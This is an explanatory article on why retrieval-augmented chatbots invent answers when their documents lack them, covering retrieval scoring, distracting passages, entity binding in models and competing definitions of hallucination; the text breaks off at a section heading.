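# Why chatbots that answer from a knowledge base make up answers when the documents lack them

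## What happens when a chatbot's documents do not contain the answer?

Many chatbots on company, school and government websites search a store of documents, called the knowledge base, for passages that seem relevant to a question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages instead of relying only on what it learned in training. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to tie answers to documents that the operator trusts. That works only if the chatbot declines questions the documents do not answer, but it often answers them anyway.

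In *Hallucination in retrieval augmented chatbot (RAG)*, a December 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described a chatbot whose knowledge base held general information about a list of schools and the curriculum each one offered. When a user asked for a particular student's curriculum, the bot gave the first one it found, which came from an arbitrary school, and added that the student went to that school.

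The developer's prompt told the model to answer from the supplied content and to reply "Sorry, I am unable to answer your query" if the answer was not there. The temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, was 0, which makes the model take the most probable word each time, so chance is not a good explanation. Stricter instructions to stay within the content did not help, but the bot did refuse once the developer removed the earlier turns of the conversation.

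All of this is one developer's unverified account. The developer posted no transcript and did not name the bot's model. The only models that anyone in the thread names are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, and the person who names them does so to report that their own bot always refused as instructed. So the case cannot show how common the fault is. Newer models have not removed it, though: Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, found three current commercial products answering anywhere from a sixth to nearly all of the test questions that their knowledge base could not support. (The three work for the vendor of one of those products.)

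### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software prepares the documents in what *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) calls the index process. The software splits each document into passages, or "chunks". Very short passages can cut an answer in half, and very long ones bring in unrelated text. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the company's hosted search service uses passages of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) by default. Consecutive passages overlap by 400 tokens, so a sentence cut at the edge of one passage usually appears whole in the neighbouring one.

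An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning in compressed form. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores each passage with its vector.

When a question arrives, the same kind of model turns it into a vector *q*. The retriever, the part of the system that picks passages, compares *q* with the vector *p* of each stored passage, typically by cosine similarity:

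cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The retriever sorts the passages by this score and keeps the top *k*. In OpenAI's service, *k* is at most 10 by default, and a developer can raise the limit to 50.

The guide gives example scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, though it shares no keywords with the question. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a moon cake still scores 28%. The Armstrong sentence is on the right topic but cannot answer the question because it contains no date, and a developer cannot tell this from the score. Developers can set a minimum score, but OpenAI warns that a higher minimum may also exclude useful passages.

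Many systems add steps around this core. A language model may first use the chat history to rewrite the question, because a request like "Explain this concept further" is useless as a search query by itself. A second model, the reranker, may reorder the passages to put the most promising first. If there are too many to fit in the prompt, another step cuts them down.

Software then combines the operator's instructions, the surviving passages, the question, and often some earlier turns into one text, called the context, which is all the model receives for that answer. The model continues this text token by token until the answer is complete. In a basic pipeline, no separate component checks whether the passages contain the answer. The same model that writes the reply also determines whether the chatbot refuses, and the operator influences this only through a sentence or two of instructions.

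### A student whom no document mentions

In an invented version of the forum case, a bot's knowledge base describes three schools. Lakeview School follows the Cambridge curriculum, Northfield Academy the International Baccalaureate, and St Brendan's College the national curriculum. A relative asks the bot which curriculum Asha Rao follows, but her name appears nowhere in the documents.

The retriever returns the three passages on school curricula because the knowledge base has nothing closer. The model now has a question that asks for a curriculum, three curricula to choose from, and an instruction to refuse if the answer is missing, so it should refuse. If it replied as the forum bot did, it would say that Asha Rao studies at Lakeview School, which follows the Cambridge curriculum. A reader who opens the source will find that Lakeview does follow that curriculum, but the model would have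 invented Asha's enrolment, and the answer about her depends on it.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers an exact test for whether retrieved passages contain enough information to answer a question. A context *C*, meaning the set of facts in the passages, is sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A′* exists that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory fail the test. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can be used in a live system, where that answer is unavailable. A context can therefore be sufficient and still wrong. For example, an outdated enrolment list would give a definite but false answer to the question about Asha.

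"Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not supply a connection that the passages lack. The Lakeview answer therefore fails, even though Cambridge is a curriculum. In an example from Joren and colleagues, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

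The documents lack the name of Asha's school, which would connect her to a curriculum. A passage showing that she attends Northfield would be enough to answer that she studies the International Baccalaureate. A passage showing only that she attends one of the three schools would not be enough, unless all three taught the same curriculum. If two pupils named Asha Rao attended different schools, the question could still be answered as long as the passages made clear which was which and gave a curriculum for each.

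Sufficiency depends on the question and the retrieved passages, so a context can be insufficient even when the answer is elsewhere in the knowledge base. Better search would fix that, but it would not help with Asha's question. Hers is an in-topic unanswerable question, meaning that it falls within the subject of the knowledge base but the knowledge base does not have the answer. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) calls such questions "out-of-database" and lists five other kinds that a RAG system should not simply answer. These are questions that are underspecified ("Is a pet allowed?", with no place named), questions that assume something false (such as the existence of a Disney resort in Georgia), gibberish, requests for a format that the system cannot produce, and requests that could cause harm. Asha's question has none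 of these defects, so its wording gives the bot no reason to hold back an answer.

Peng and colleagues rate out-of-database questions as easy for models. But they generated their test questions from recent news articles, and I would not expect the rating to hold for a question about a curriculum when the prompt contains three curricula.

What counts as a good answer also depends on whether the model may use its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Joren and colleagues want the model to answer whenever the passages and this knowledge are together sufficient. The forum developer wanted answers from the content only. For questions about a private individual like Asha, both policies give the same result, because training supplies nothing about her school. But if someone asks the school bot where the International Baccalaureate began, only the first policy allows it to answer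 "Geneva", which is true but appears in none of the documents.

### Truth, support and refusal

The Geneva reply is an unsupported answer because the passages do not back it, whether or not it is true. A plainly false answer would be that Northfield follows the Cambridge curriculum, which the documents contradict. The reply about Asha is a wrong-entity answer, a kind of unsupported answer that takes a fact the documents state about one entity (a particular person, organisation, place or product) and applies it to another. It could be true, since a guess among three schools will sometimes be right, but the relative who asked has no way to tell whether it is.

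Commercial products also make the mistake seen in the Lakeview example, linking a real source to a person who has no connection to it. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge, Brinkema, decided. The researchers think the search probably retrieved the case because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the word "judge" was frequent.

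A chatbot is right to decline the question about Asha, but declining to give Northfield's curriculum when the Northfield passage is in the prompt is an over-refusal. A chatbot that refused every question would never invent an enrolment, but it would also withhold answers that its documents contain. Do Rosario and colleagues traced a third of their own company's failures in pilot runs to refusals where the retrieved text contained the answer.

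### What studies count as a hallucination

Researchers and vendors differ on which of these outcomes they call "hallucination", so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes's address is 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might call it correct.

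Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, describe the disagreement as one between two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is untrue. An answer that adds a true claim to what the reference says therefore fails only the first criterion. The team compared automatic graders with human labels for factual correctness on 900 answers. For most pairings of grader and answering model, agreement improved when the grader's instructions switched from the first criterion to the second. They object to using faithfulness in tests of general knowledge, but accept that it is often the right target for RAG.

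Applied to the claim that Asha attends Lakeview, with the knowledge base as the reference, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | She attends another school | She does attend Lakeview |
|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Hallucination | Correct answer |
| Valjakka and colleagues, faithfulness | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Valjakka and colleagues, factual correctness | Hallucination | No hallucination |
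| Do Rosario and colleagues | Factual hallucination and "grounding violation" | "Grounding violation" only |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Hallucination | Hallucination if the bot cites the Lakeview page as proof, otherwise an incomplete answer |
| Liu and colleagues | No hallucination, truth unknown | No hallucination, truth unknown |

The last row looks odd because Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false in a chosen "reference world", and the school documents don't establish whether the enrolment claim is true or false. Adding the schools' enrolment records to the reference world would change the verdict in the first column.

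Vendors use "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and the Wilgarten answer would pass that standard because its link leads to a real case. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall without documents from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with 80 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 refusals would therefore have a hallucination rate of 60%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 12% of the questions.

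### Refusal failure among other RAG errors

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts RAG errors into sixteen types across four stages: splitting documents, retrieval, reranking and generation. One of the generation errors is "Abstention Failure", in which the bot answers a question it should have declined. In the paper's example, someone asks how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages cover 2018 but not fundraising, and the bot replies that the company raised nothing. Barnett and colleagues had earlier listed this fault first among seven, calling it "Missing Content".

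Most of the other types concern questions that the documents can answer. The retriever may miss the right passage, the reranker may drop it, or the model may leave out part of it or get a sum wrong. "Fabricated Content", the type that sounds most like the forum case, covers only answerable questions. "Misinterpretation" includes mixing up facts about two defendants in a court case, which resembles a wrong-entity answer, but the documents in that example also contained what the user wanted.

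The boundaries between error types are loose, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge. In four of their sixteen examples the correct reply is "Unable to answer", and each of the four is listed under a different type. One asks which stock exchange a firm called Retail Emporium trades on. Some irrelevant passages mention New York, and the bot answers with the New York Stock Exchange. This closely resembles Asha's case, but they classify it as a reranking error, "Low Precision", because irrelevant passages reached the model.

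An automatic classifier sorted 832 wrong answers from one English dataset and put only 6 under Abstention Failure, compared with 229 under missed retrieval and 178 under misinterpretation. The count of 6 is weak evidence that refusal failures are rare, because some of them are probably under other headings and the classifier matched human annotators on the error type only 40.3% of the time. The human annotators assigned each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. Under that rule, a wrong answer to a question like Asha's tends to count as a search failure for passing on irrelevant passages, even though the knowledge base had no relevant ones.

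## Why does the search step return passages about the wrong thing?

A retriever returns its top *k* passages even when none contains the answer, unless the developer has set a minimum score. If no document mentions the person asked about, the top passages will be those that best match the rest of the question.

The scores in this table are made up, but they show how this could happen with the school bot.

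| Passage in the knowledge base | "Which curriculum does Asha Rao follow?" | "Which curriculum does Northfield Academy follow?" | "What do children learn at Northfield?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeview School follows the Cambridge curriculum | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Northfield Academy follows the International Baccalaureate | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| St Brendan's College follows the national curriculum | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
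| Northfield Academy's term dates | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Price list for school uniforms | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

With *k* = 3, the search returns all three curriculum passages for the question about Asha. The word "curriculum" matches each of them and her name matches none, so their order depends on small differences in wording that are unrelated to her. The Lakeview passage ranks first by 0.01.

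A minimum score would not solve this. Any cutoff high enough to remove the Lakeview passage from the first column (0.58) would also remove the Northfield passage from the last column (0.55), which does answer its question. The score is a single number for the whole text, so an unmatched name and a loosely worded question can lower it by the same amount.

### A name that matches nothing

Retrievers do respond to names when the passages contain them. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, broke similarity scores down into contributions from individual words. If the question's vector is a sum of parts, one for each word, and the passage's vector is too, then their product is a sum over all pairs of words:

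*q* · *p* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ

In their examples, matching the name of the entity in the question raised a passage's score more than containing the answer did. For Asha's question, "Asha" and "Rao" would add little to any school's score, so "curriculum" would determine the ranking.

The same team tested how often retrievers rank a passage that repeats a name above one that contains the answer. In each of 250 pairs, one passage repeated the entity's name but lacked the answer, and the other contained the answer in the middle of eight sentences on an unrelated subject. All eight retrievers ranked the passage without the answer higher in at least 92% of the pairs. The team designed these pairs to combine several weaknesses at once, so 92% is not a failure rate for ordinary documents. When the two passages differed only in their opening sentence, and both opening sentences contained the name,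 the better retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher. Still, if the school bot's knowledge base included a newsletter item about Asha Rao winning the long jump, that item could well come first for a question about her curriculum.

The closest test of a name that matches nothing is in Bao (2026). *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* used synthetic voices with four English accents to read out questions, transcribed the recordings by machine and passed the transcripts to several RAG systems. One question was which of two films, *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel*, has the director who was born earlier. In one transcript, the first title became "Honourable Peter Vijay". The basic system answered correctly when given the clean text but named the other film when given this transcript. According to Bao, the rest of the question, including the intact title, had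 the most influence on the search after the first title was garbled.

That is a single case, and Bao did not measure how much each word contributed, but the overall counts also suggest that corrupted names contribute to failures. Of the questions in that set that the basic system got right from text but wrong from a transcript, 87% to 94% had a corrupted name, depending on the accent. A simple program labeled these cases, and in 30% to 40% of them the transcript was also badly garbled overall, so the names may not explain every failure.

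In both Bao's test and Asha's case, the name in the question matches nothing in the index, so the search has to rank passages by the rest of the question. The match fails in Bao's test because the question was damaged, even though the right documents existed. Asha's question is intact, but the documents don't mention her.

### How distracting are the retrieved passages?

The three school passages can do harm even though they contain nothing about Asha. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an answerless passage draws an answer from a model. They gave the model a question *q* and one passage *p*, with an instruction to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. They define the distracting effect of the passage as

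DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.9, the passage's distracting effect is therefore 0.1. The researchers first removed any passage that contained or implied the correct answer. The score also rises if the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from what it learned in training, so they use it mainly to compare passages for the same question. The model can't raise the score this way when asked about Asha, because it learned nothing about Asha in training.

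The team tested seven open models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from four public collections, using Wikipedia as the knowledge base. Passages without the answer were more distracting when they ranked near the top, and adding a reranker made the top-ranked ones more distracting still. According to the researchers, such a passage ranks high because the retriever wrongly scores it as relevant. If the reranker makes the same error, the passage is even more likely to mislead the language model. Much the same passages misled all seven models, so switching from one to another would probably not have helped much.

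For one mid-sized model, 72% of scores were either below 0.2 or above 0.8, which means that it usually either refused or answered with confidence. Passages scoring above 0.8, called hard distractors, lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was also in the prompt. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the correct passage alone and 75.2% with a hard distractor beside it. Falcon-3-3B, one of the smallest, fell from 78.5% to 67.1%. Across all seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, compared with half a point to 5 points for passages scoring below 0.2.

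Hard distractors, passages that lack the answer but are likely to mislead the model, are common in ordinary search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that when the search used embeddings, the top ten passages included at least one for more than 60% of questions. A single model with 7 billion parameters scored how distracting each passage was. Retrievers that found more of the right passages also returned more distracting ones. Reordering the passages in the prompt made little difference, because the positions that helped a correct passage also strengthened a distracting one.

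Removing some of the distractors may not help much either. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that as hard distractors replace harmless filler, a disproportionate share of the loss in accuracy comes with the first 10% of them, across the models and question sets tested. A filter that lets even a few through could therefore leave most of that loss in place.

One result from Amiraz and colleagues complicates the obvious explanation of the school bot's mistake. They also had a language model write four kinds of distracting passages. On average, the most distracting kind gave a wrong answer with a hedge, such as "may have been built". The least distracting kind covered a closely related topic, and the samples of this kind look a lot like wrong-entity cases. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, the sample passage gives his son Robert's. For a question about which film features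 Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again", another names films that used two of his other songs. The Willie Nelson passage had a distracting effect below 0.04 on six of the seven models.

So models often don't answer from a passage that plainly states a fact about something else, and they might not answer from a single passage about Lakeview's curriculum either. But this result may not carry over to the Lakeview passage. That passage comes from a retriever, and passages from the standard retriever were among the most distracting in the study. The entities are also related differently. Robert Lincoln is plainly not Abraham Lincoln, whereas a pupil could attend Lakeview, and the model only has to assume the pupil is enrolled there to get an answer from the passage. None of the four kinds of passage isolates that relation. The study also scores the distracting effect of one passage at a time,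 while the search for Asha's question returns three.

### Names lost in splitting and embedding

When software splits a document into passages, some passages may not name the entity they describe, even if the document names it clearly elsewhere. Suppose Northfield's prospectus has the school's name in its title and, two pages later, the sentence "Pupils follow the International Baccalaureate from the age of eleven." The passage with that sentence may not mention any school. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar problem with long sections under a single heading. The heading gives the topic of the whole section, but a search may return only one or two passages from the middle, without the definitions at the start or the conditions at the end.

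*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often search returned text from the wrong document. Each question concerned one contract in a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from other contracts. This measure counts every returned passage equally, so a search that ranked one right passage ahead of nineteen wrong ones would score 95%.

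One question was whether a company called Evelozcity allowed the other party to develop similar information independently. The top result was the title of an agreement from a different company, ROI Corporation. The clause that answers the question refers only to "the Recipient", so nothing in its text connects it to Evelozcity.

Reuter and colleagues then wrote a summary of about 150 characters for each document and added it to the start of each of that document's passages before embedding. The summary for the Evelozcity agreement included the company's name, and the search found the right clause. Across four collections of legal documents, the summaries roughly halved the rate of wrong-document passages, which suggests that much of the original error came from losing context when the documents were split. More detailed summaries, designed with legal experts to bring out what distinguished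 each contract, did no better overall. In the Evelozcity case, the search with these summaries found the right agreement but returned its opening lines, which were useless.

Even when a passage contains a name, its vector may represent the name poorly. An embedding model has to fit every text into the same number of dimensions, so fine distinctions can disappear. A review, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), calls the result "entity blindness". The vector may capture that a question asks for a location without distinguishing the right place from similar ones. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embedding models can fail to recognise entities even in simple cases.

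Some entities are consistently harder to find than others. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) took a large random sample of entities with Wikipedia pages and searched for each one using encyclopedia paragraphs about things linked to it, such as a church's architectural style. A search succeeded if it ranked the entity in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Random ordering would succeed about 6% of the time, and Contriever, a widely used retriever, managed about 11%. Other retrievers did much better. An entity's vector alone predicted with moderate accuracy how often a retriever would find it, so the misses are not entirely random. However, because the searches used text about related things, the 11% does not show how often a search fails when the question contains the entity's own name.

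A test on name matching suggests a smaller effect. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared embedding search alone with a combination of embeddings and character matching. Character matching easily links the misspelling "Montegomery" to "Montgomery", but only embeddings can link "OKC" to "Oklahoma City". When embedding search could return more candidates, it did as well alone as the combination did on average. For short place names with no country or region, it was about one point less accurate.

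Weak representation of names matters even for Asha's question, which no search could answer. If the vector barely encodes a name, a question about an unlisted pupil has a vector much like that of a question about a listed one.

### Near-identical records

School directories, product catalogues and company reports contain many records with almost the same wording but different names. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) tested search on the risk sections of annual reports from 5,210 companies, split into 508,714 passages. One question asked what manufacturing and supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed. The top eight passages all discussed supply-chain risk, but none came from Moderna. They came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. The same question had succeeded when the collection held only one month of filings. As the collection grew, it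 included more passages on the right topic from the wrong company.

Amin used a small embedding model that could not process the longest passages in full, so a stronger system might perform better. The test also had only 20 questions, and five of them were of the Moderna kind.

The bot that relied on this search mostly did not invent answers. Over 60 attempts, it refused 39 times, gave 12 answers without a citation and passed 9 times, with no recorded falsehoods. Each passage in its prompt was labelled with the name of the company it came from, which may have helped the model recognise that the passages were about other firms. But the scoring program may have missed some falsehoods, because it recorded one only if an answer named a company from a list of wrong ones or cited a wrong filing. An answer that attributed a risk from Entegris's report to Moderna, without citing anything, could have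 counted as "uncited".

Matching on names can confuse different people or things that share a name. All six falsehoods in Amin's tests came from another system, which wrote database queries and merged different people who shared a surname. *HiKEY* (2026) describes a related failure in passage search, where several unrelated Wikipedia articles mention "Apollo". The retriever can pick the wrong article because of the shared word, and further passages from that article then reinforce the mistake. A school bot could make the same kind of mistake if its documents mentioned a teacher called Rao.

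Developers run into these problems in practice. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 practitioners. Two had trouble telling whether two entries referred to the same entity or only had similar names, and one of them added that the same abbreviation could mean different things in different documents. Two others mentioned records, such as addresses and product pages, that were too alike to tell apart reliably. The interviews cannot show how common the problem is, because the sample was small and came from the researchers' own network, and nearly all the systems were still in development. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MES-RAG*, call the problem "Confusion Among Similar Entities" and propose storing and searching each entity's information separately.

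Similar records also cause errors after the search, when the model reads what the retriever returned. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of distractor in prompts of a fixed length and found that those in the same format as the correct record reduced accuracy the most. The prompts in that test also contained the correct record, whereas for the question about Asha, the model receives only records about something else.

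## Why does the model give a fact about one entity to another?

The answer to Asha's question depends on two facts:

attends(Asha, *S*) and teaches(*S*, *C*), therefore follows(Asha, *C*)

Here *S* is a school and *C* is a curriculum. The documents contain only the fact that *S* uses *C*, so a bot that names a curriculum for her has to invent her enrolment at *S*, as the forum bot did for its student. If she were enrolled there, the rest of the answer would follow.

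Two other bad replies would go wrong in different ways from the Lakeview reply:

| Reply | What the documents contain | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asha attends Lakeview, so she follows the Cambridge curriculum | Lakeview's curriculum | Her enrolment |
| Asha attends Northfield, so she follows the Cambridge curriculum | Northfield's name and Lakeview's curriculum | Her enrolment, and the wrong curriculum for Northfield |
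| Asha attends Hillcrest, so she follows the Montessori curriculum | Nothing about Hillcrest or Montessori | Her enrolment, the school and its curriculum |

Searching the documents for "Hillcrest" is enough to catch the error in the last reply. A similar search would not catch the error in the Lakeview reply, because the documents contain both the school and its curriculum. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn that invented entities can look supported when their keywords also occur in the retrieved passages. One part of their detector gives a name the top score of 1 if it appears word for word in the evidence, as "Lakeview School" does. The team added further tests because such matches can be accidental.

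In the Northfield reply, the model attributes one school's curriculum to another. Research on how models match facts to entities is mostly about this kind of error. In the Lakeview reply, the model attributes the curriculum to the right school and gets only the enrolment wrong, so that research can explain at most part of this reply.

The order of the reply may also matter, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If the forum bot named the curriculum first, it may have generated the claim about enrolment because it fit that first statement, rather than using the claim to work out the answer. There is no way to tell without a transcript.

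### How a model links facts to entities

A model that receives the three school passages has to keep track internally of which curriculum belongs to which school, which researchers call binding. When the pairs first appear in the prompt, the model can't have learned them in training, so it has to link them as it processes the text.

An early account comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They told models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. In their account, the model marks Alice and France with one internal tag, and Bob and Thailand with another. To answer, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. They call the tag a binding ID and propose that the model simply adds it, as a vector, to the vector for the name:

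representation of name *e* in pair *k* = *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)

The term *f*(*e*) encodes the name, and *b*(*k*) encodes the pair that the name belongs to. If this is right, swapping the tags on the two names should also swap the answers. When the researchers did this in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. When they also swapped the tags on the countries, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

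The model also records the order of the list, and that order affects which fact it links to which entity. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used lists of seven pairs. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the model's internal space that tracks an item's place in the list. When they moved Box Z one step along that direction, Llama 2 answered that the box contained the stone. When they moved it two steps, the model answered that it contained the map. So a model can give one entity's fact to another if its record of an entity's place in the list is off by one, although here the researchers introduced the error on purpose.

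Order alone does not explain what happens in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three mechanisms that work together. Their basic example is a text in which Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie:

- The positional mechanism works by place. Asked who loves pie, the model locates pie in the second clause and returns the person in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism works by name. Asked what Ann loves, the model looks for the word paired with "Ann". This is possible because "pie" comes after "Ann", so the model can store information about Ann at the word "pie".
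- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. Asked who loves pie, the model can't look for information about pie at the word "Ann", because it processed that word before it reached "pie". Instead it stores a pointer back to "Ann" at the word "pie" and follows it.

To tell the mechanisms apart, the team used pairs of prompts. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of the second prompt and copied it into the model's run on the first. The answer then shows which kind of information the model was using:

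| Information in the copied state | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The second clause (positional) | Jam |
| The partner of "Ann" (lexical) | Ale |
| The word "pie" (reflexive) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

The team ran tests of this kind on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 pairs or triples in the list, position determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained much of the rest. Many of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from places close to the one the copied state indicated, which means the model had roughly the right place in the list but gave a neighbour's fact.

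The researchers combined the three mechanisms into a score for each item *i* in the list:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · N(*i*; *i*ₚ, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *i*ₗ] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *i*ᵣ]

The first term is a bell curve centred on *i*ₚ, the item that the positional mechanism indicates. The curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle, so neighbours of a middle item also get high scores. Each of the other two terms adds a bonus to the one item that its mechanism, lexical or reflexive, picks. When fitted to a small Gemma model, the formula matched the model's actual preferences with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version based on position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely.

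Real passages contain a lot of text between entities. When the team put filler sentences between the items, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first item. The gaps between items in this test were at most 500 tokens. OpenAI's default passages are 800 tokens long, so the curricula of two schools could be that far apart in a real prompt. But the school bot has only three schools to distinguish, and position works much better in short lists.

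### When the name is not in the prompt

Nearly all of these experiments test the model on an entity that appears in the prompt. No passage mentions Asha, so applying the results to her is an inference. Two side results are closer to her case.

Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's internal representations of one person and that person's country with those of another person and country, then asked about the original person. The model's predictions became roughly uniform because it no longer had a link between that person and a country.

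Gur-Arieh and colleagues took an internal state from one prompt and copied it into another that lacked the name or object the state pointed to. The small Gemma model then relied on position alone, and its answers were scattered around the position the state indicated. In their formula, the last two terms had nothing to match, so only the bell curve remained. The curve's centre came from the first prompt, where the missing name or object did have a position, but a question about Asha supplies no such position.

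The same team also checked whether the model blocks answers that do not occur in the prompt. They copied in a state from one layer later, when the model had already retrieved its answer from the other prompt. The model gave that answer even though it was not in the prompt being answered, so this model did not block unsupported answers at that stage. Both teams looked at which answer the model preferred, and neither tested whether a chatbot instructed to refuse would do so.

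If these results carry over, the model has no link from "Asha" to any school, and minor influences could determine which school it names. That would fit the forum bot's arbitrary choice but not explain why it took the first school it found. Feng and Steinhardt saw the opposite bias, in which countries became more likely answers as the researchers moved them later in the prompt, whichever person they belonged to. The first school may have been the retriever's top result, or the prompt may have drawn attention to it in some other way.

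### Wrong answers when the right link is there

A model can also have the right link internally and still give the wrong answer. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often this happens. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens, then a request for the action paired with one of the nouns. The researchers reshuffled the pairs for every trial so that a model could not answer from memory.

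They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to identify the correct action. On trials the model got wrong, the probe was right 29% of the time for the median model and 65% for the best case, OPT-1.3B. Guessing at random among the eight listed actions would be right 12.5% of the time. So the correct link was often readable in some models, but the probe usually missed it in a typical one.

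When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question, the probe's output changed with the noun more often than chance in 15 of the 16 models. This means the probe was not just detecting the last action in the list or the presence of certain words.

The team also tried to correct the answers. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the model's internal state away from its own answer and towards the probe's, which didn't require knowing the correct answer. Using shorter lists and longer interference text, they raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 89%, gained less than one point. But the method also made between 3% and 36% of the originally correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

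A random shift of the same size repaired 2% to 18% of errors, far fewer than the probe's direction did in most models. This is good evidence that the internal link can affect the answer, at least in this task. However, the task is synthetic, with one-token answers, and the models have 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The two most accurate models made too few mistakes for the researchers to measure how often the probe was right on them. The method also requires access to a model's internal state, which users of hosted chatbots normally don't have.

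The correction would not help with Asha's question, because the prompt contains no correct link to recover. This kind of probe has to select one of the listed actions, with no option for "none of these". A similar probe for curricula would therefore select a curriculum for Asha too, and the correction would then either push the model towards a different guess or leave its first guess unchanged.

### Tests that mix up names

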